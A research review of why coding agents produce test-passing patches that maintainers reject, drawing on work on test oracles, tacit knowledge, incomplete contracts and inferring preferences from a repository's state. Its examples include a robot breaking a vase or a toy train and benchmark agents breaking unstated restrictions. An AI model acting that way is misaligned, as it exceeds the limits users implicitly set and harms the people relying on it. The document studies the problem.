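Automated reviewers are moderately useful for catching bugs and problems with unusual inputs. These were among the categories where the tools tested in c-CRAB did best, perhaps because the fault is usually visible in the changed lines. A maintainer could reasonably use such a tool to find some bugs early, but not to confirm that a patch has none.

The tools had low success rates on documentation and design in c-CRAB. For maintainability, which includes consistency with the rest of the project, they passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the tests. They also commented on all three subjects much less often than people did. In one pull request to the Lightning machine-learning library, a reviewer asked the author to write `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` instead of `IS_COLAB` to match existing code, a change that nothing in the patch would have suggested.

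DesignLore shows that a project's history can help with design, but its recall of 0.411 is too low for maintainers to skip their own review. No training experiment described here had maintainers review the resulting patches, so there is no direct evidence that an agent has learned to meet a project's unwritten requirements. Scope may be the easiest of these requirements to train for next, because a program can measure how much more a patch changes than it needs to, at least on tasks that already have a minimal fix.

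## Why a specification leaves requirements out

Prompts, contribution guides, rubrics and rewards have all left out something that reviewers wanted. Careful drafting would add some of what is missing, but research on software testing, knowledge and contracts gives reasons to expect that gaps would remain.

### Two overlapping sets of patches

For a given task, an agent might write some patches that pass the tests but that the maintainers would reject, and others that the maintainers would accept but that fail the tests. The forty-line repair of Django's username pattern passes the tests, but the maintainers would probably reject it. A good pylint patch that doesn't name its function `get_annotation` could fail the tests even though the maintainers would accept it.

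A passing test result is only as informative as the share of *T* that lies in *M*:

share = (patches in both *T* and *M*) ÷ (patches in *T*)

The share of test-passing patches that maintainers would accept depends on who writes the patches as well as on the tests, because each patch is weighted by how often its author would write it. In METR's experiment, the same maintainers accepted about 40% of the agents' patches and 68% of the golden patches, the original human-written fixes, though both sets had passed the same tests. Tests may have served projects well for years partly because most contributors already knew what the maintainers wanted.

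Even a careful agent can often miss at least one requirement that the tests don't check. Suppose a test-passing patch must meet seven further requirements, and the agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all seven in only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of patches. If it always met one of them, such as documentation, the figure would rise only to 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%. Meeting each of the seven 95% of the time would raise it to 70%. To meet all seven in 90% of patches, the agent would have to meet each one about 98.5% of the time.

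Real failures are probably correlated, which changes both the total and the best remedy:

| How the failures relate | All seven met | After perfecting one requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No patch has more than one | 30% | 40% |
| Independent | 48% | 53% |
| A patch fails all seven or none | 90% | 90% |

A shared cause would produce a result between the last two rows. Suppose the agent reads the neighbouring files in half its runs, and meets each requirement 98% of the time when it reads them and 82% of the time when it doesn't. It still meets each requirement 90% of the time on average, but it meets all seven in 56% of patches. Getting it to meet one of the requirements every time would raise that to 59%, while getting it to read the neighbouring files every time would raise it to 87%.

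It would be useful to know whether patches with one fault tend to have others. Most studies of rejected patches can't show this because they record only one main reason for each rejection.

### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. The oracle for a function that squares numbers is easy to write because the output must equal the input times itself. Few programs have such a formula. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys what testers do instead. Testers may derive an oracle from an earlier version of the program, much as SWE-bench does with its pass-to-pass tests, or rely on obvious signs of failure such as a crash.

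Barr and colleagues define two properties of an oracle by comparing it with a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. They note that oracles cannot in general be both. A sound test suite for patches would put all of *T* inside *M*, and a complete one would put all of *M* inside *T*. SWE-bench's tests are neither sound nor complete, since they accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones.

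When no automatic oracle is adequate, a person is the final source of information and may know about "informal specifications, expectations, norms and domain specific information". Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that the survey collected, only 56 were about coping without an automatic oracle.

A code reviewer acts as this human oracle but also judges qualities that a test oracle does not cover. Barr and colleagues define a test oracle over what a program does when it runs, which can include its running time and power consumption. Renaming a variable from `data2` to `unpaid_invoices` does not change how a function runs. Even a perfect test oracle would therefore miss bad names and unnecessary edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

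According to the survey, correctness may also come down to a subjective human assessment. In that case, *M* differs between reviewers because they often disagree, and no test suite could match all its versions.

### Tacit knowledge

Someone who can recognise a good patch may still be unable to define one. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi sums up a general argument of this kind as "we can know more than we can tell".

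*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with the example of a cyclist, who knows how to keep their balance but usually can't explain it. Recognising a face is similar. British police had a file of 550 sets of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. Polanyi adds that medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but have to practise at the bedside before they can use that knowledge.

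Polanyi argues that people can teach these skills without being able to put them fully into words, but only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill in what the instructions leave out. He accepts that studying a skill can reveal some of its parts. But a list of parts is still incomplete, because the learner must also discover how to combine them.

The argument fits some of what reviewers do. Google's rule that names should be as descriptive as possible "within reason" helps only a reader who already has a sense of what is reasonable. A maintainer may also find a design clumsy before working out why, and the reason they write down may not cover the next clumsy design.

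Many unwritten requirements are not tacit in this sense, however. The maintainer of the invented `read_size` function could easily have told the agent to use `clean_value`, but nobody thought to mention it. Contributors can read Django's rule against f-strings in translatable messages, so tacit knowledge doesn't explain why an agent would break a rule like that.

Tacit knowledge can still be learned. Polanyi's diagnosticians learn from cases and a teacher's guidance, and a model can also learn from examples that nobody has turned into rules. If Polanyi is right, agents should learn the harder parts of review better from many reviewed patches than from a longer guide.

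### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem, in which one person (the principal) pays another (the agent, in an older sense of the word) to do a job. Ideally, their contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why such contracts are routinely impossible to write and argues that the same is true of the reward functions used to train AI. The table pairs most of the paper's reasons with examples from code review.

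| Why people leave contracts incomplete | Parallel in code review |
|---|---|
| They can't think of every situation | Nobody had warned against `distinct()` before it broke queries on `point` columns |
| Drafting takes effort | A list of every helper function would be long and soon out of date |
| An enforcer couldn't verify the term | No conventional tool can tell whether a name is clear |
| They plan to renegotiate when they know more | The reviewer comments and the author revises |
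| They expect a third party to settle disputes | Python's steering council rules on unclear cases of compatibility |

The last two are reasons to leave a contract incomplete on purpose. A maintainer who expects to review a patch has less need to write down every requirement first, so an incomplete issue can be a sensible choice, but it works badly if nobody reviews the patch.

Incomplete contracts between people usually work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker hired to carry boxes across a room, under a contract that pays for each box and does not mention vases. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, because courts and shared customs add implied terms to the contract. A worker who broke the vase could lose money, damage their reputation or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path.

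The patch in the invented `read_size` example causes a harmful side effect by renaming a public parameter. The user's report didn't forbid the change, but an experienced contributor would know to avoid it without being told.

Adding "don't break vases" to the contract would not solve the general problem. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, the worker should perhaps knock the vase over, unless the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that AI will have to learn to predict which actions a particular community would consider wrong, and weigh that judgment when deciding what to do, rather than follow a fixed list of norms. In code review, the community is the project, and two projects can have opposite rules.

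The analogy is weaker on enforcement. A person who sends careless patches risks their standing with the maintainers, but a coding agent has no career to protect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that outside penalties are hard to apply to AI. This may help explain why so many projects want a named person to take responsibility for an AI-written patch.

Economists have studied jobs where only some of the work can be measured. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs. It can be better to weaken the reward for the measurable part, as schools do when they pay teachers a salary instead of a bonus for test scores. Similarly, training a coding agent harder on test results could make the rest of its work worse.

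There is little evidence of such a decline in coding agents. In METR's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Claude Opus 4 on both the tests and code quality. Training can sometimes improve both at once, whereas a human worker who spends more time on one task has less time for another.

### What an agent could infer from a repository

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. A robot carrying a box through a room could therefore learn about its owner's preferences from the state of the room. If Alice has been walking around the room and its vase is unbroken, she probably cares about the vase. The robot could learn much less from the carpet, which would look the same whether or not she cared about walking on it.

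Their algorithm considers what Alice might have wanted, simulates how she might have acted, and asks how likely each set of preferences was to produce the room as it now is:

*p*(state | preferences) = the sum of *p*(history | preferences) over all histories that end in that state

The method chooses the preferences that make the present state most likely, taking into account how plausible they were to begin with. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of those preferences and its stated task.

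The same reasoning works for a repository. Suppose an agent is deciding whether a function should raise an error for a malformed value. Perhaps 95% of functions raise one in a project that requires it, and perhaps 50% do in a project with no preference. Finding one function that raises an error then favours the requirement by 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9 to 1. Five such functions favour it by 1.9⁵, or about 25 to 1, provided their authors decided independently. If four of them are copies of the fifth, the evidence is closer to 1.9 to 1.

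Inferring preferences is more flexible than penalising every change. In one simulated room, a robot penalised for any change broke a moving toy train so that its position would stay the same. It also failed a task that required it to replace a train's battery to keep the train running. A coding agent penalised for every changed line might leave out the tests and documentation that reviewers want.

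Shah and colleagues demonstrate the idea only in small simulated worlds whose rules the robot already knows. They also describe limits that would apply to code:

- The robot learned nothing about a vase that was far from Alice's known route, and broke it. Django's existing code may likewise have contained no sign of the trouble that `distinct()` would cause.
- Inferred preferences usually favour leaving things as they are, while the task requires a change. A bug is also part of the existing code, and an agent that trusts the code too much could preserve it.
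- Some things people value are not the result of anyone's choices. Shah and colleagues' example is oxygen in the air. A program may likewise be fast only because nobody has used it on a large file.

A repository contains more evidence than a single view of a room because it includes earlier versions, commit messages and often the arguments behind a decision. This history could show whether a pattern is a deliberate rule, an accident or a convention the project is trying to abandon. The last case matters because agents in Zhu and colleagues' trials kept copying an old convention when they had no guidance.

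### From code review to other agents

Agents that book travel, manage files or run business software also receive a stated task, and a program can often check whether they finished it. But their users have limits in mind that neither the stated task nor the check includes.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different parts of the instructions from 48 such tasks and ran 20 combinations of models and agent software on them. Completion means producing the required result, compliance means respecting the original restrictions, and success requires both.

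| Instructions | Completed | Complied | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal is easy to notice because the agent usually fails to finish. When the restrictions were missing, every completed run broke one, but a test that checked only for completion would not have caught this. The published estimates imply that agents asked for clarification in roughly 5 to 10% of those runs.

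The researchers deliberately included tools that led to protected information or forbidden actions, and judged agents by restrictions the agents had not received. A careful person might have guessed some of those restrictions but not others. The 4.7% therefore does not measure how often agents behave unreasonably.

The unstated requirements in *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) were meant to be ones an agent could discover. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space implicitly excludes active projects and files with no backup. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 simulated phone tasks. Most tasks had three to five requirements, and a model that met each of four independent requirements 83% of the time would get about the same result. The benchmark overstates how often such failures occur in ordinary use because the researchers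 discarded any task that all the leading models passed.

Both benchmarks support the claim that an agent can finish a task and still break unstated requirements. They don't show that the gap is as large in other kinds of work as METR found it to be in code. Big software projects have unusually many conventions, while some other tasks have very few, such as chess, where the rules state the goal completely.

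Code also differs from other work in ways that limit an agent's mistakes. Projects keep extensive records from which an agent can learn what is required. A maintainer can usually undo a bad patch with one command, and a reviewer often sees it before it takes effect. An agent that sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file may have no such safeguards. If agents miss requirements even in well-documented projects, they may miss more where records are poorer. But people may also give agents fewer powers there or watch them more closely.

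### Three readings of the gap

People who agree that agents miss reviewers' requirements can still disagree about why, and each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | If agents receive the requirement | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Agents lack context | They nearly always meet it | Capable newcomers make the same mistakes |
| Training omits what people value | They often break it even when able to meet it | The same faults recur across projects, and a different reward reduces them |
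| The requirements mainly serve human readers | Patches look better but the software works no better | Agents work just as well in code that breaks the conventions |

In *AM-Bench*, agents with complete instructions had a compliance rate of 98.7%, which fits the missing-context explanation. OpenAI's experience, described in *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), fits it too. The company's Codex agent wrote an entire product of about a million lines over five months. Early progress was slow because the agent lacked tools and structure, and the engineers found that anything it couldn't access during a task effectively did not exist for it. One big instruction file failed, partly because it took up context the agent needed for the task and went out of date. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents, and wrote linters whose error messages explain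 how to fix each violation.

OpenAI sells Codex, and Lopopolo reports no comparison with another approach. *Harness Engineering*, a reply on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also cautions that such tools "can only go so far" in making developers' experience explicit.

Many working patches in SWE-Gate broke a constraint the agent had received, so missing context cannot be the whole explanation. The restrictions in *AM-Bench* were mostly on what agents could change, whereas SWE-Gate's constraints often required extra work. Context may therefore help more to prevent forbidden actions than to produce a better design.

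A lack of project context can't explain why METR's maintainers found GPT-5's code much weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the same issues, because it would have affected both models. The difference must come mainly from the models or the software running them, though it could reflect skill as well as training rewards. A researcher could separate these two causes by showing a model its own patch beside one that meets the project's requirements. If the model reliably recognises the better patch but keeps writing the worse one, lack of understanding is probably not the cause.

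Some people in industry think that conventions mainly serve human readers. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the rules of a team at the software company StrongDM, which include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team's agents write code from specifications and scenarios and keep revising it. This makes a complete specification more important, because no reviewer will notice what it omits.

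OpenAI's team takes a less absolute view. Lopopolo accepts code that doesn't match human stylistic preferences if it is correct, maintainable and legible to later agents. But the team has turned other preferences into automatic checks, including naming conventions, file size limits and strict rules about which parts of the program may depend on others. Codex copied poor patterns as readily as good ones, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Agents now do much of that work.

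Experiments also suggest that tidy code helps agents, though not always in ways that tests detect:

- Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, had models restructure 5,000 short Python programs. The risk of breaking a program was 15 to 30% lower if it scored well on a measure of how easily people can understand code. Some of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the measure, and the programs came from programming contests.
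- *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared matched clean and messy versions of the same projects in 660 runs of Claude Code. The pass rate didn't change, but in clean code the agent used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already opened 34% less often.
- *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) found that guiding an agent with a code-quality measure helped it restructure fairly healthy code. In badly degraded Java and Python, the guidance made the results worse.

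These results count against the prediction that agents work just as well in messy code, but they cover only single tasks, and the problems caused by poor structure may build up over years. Lopopolo says the OpenAI team doesn't yet know how well an entirely agent-written system will hold together over years. CodeThread, a method introduced in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), has the same agent build on either a human's code or another agent's and compares how often this second task succeeds.

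Even if agents eventually do all the maintenance, only some requirements could disappear. The tense of a commit message may no longer matter, but renaming a public parameter will still break users' programs.
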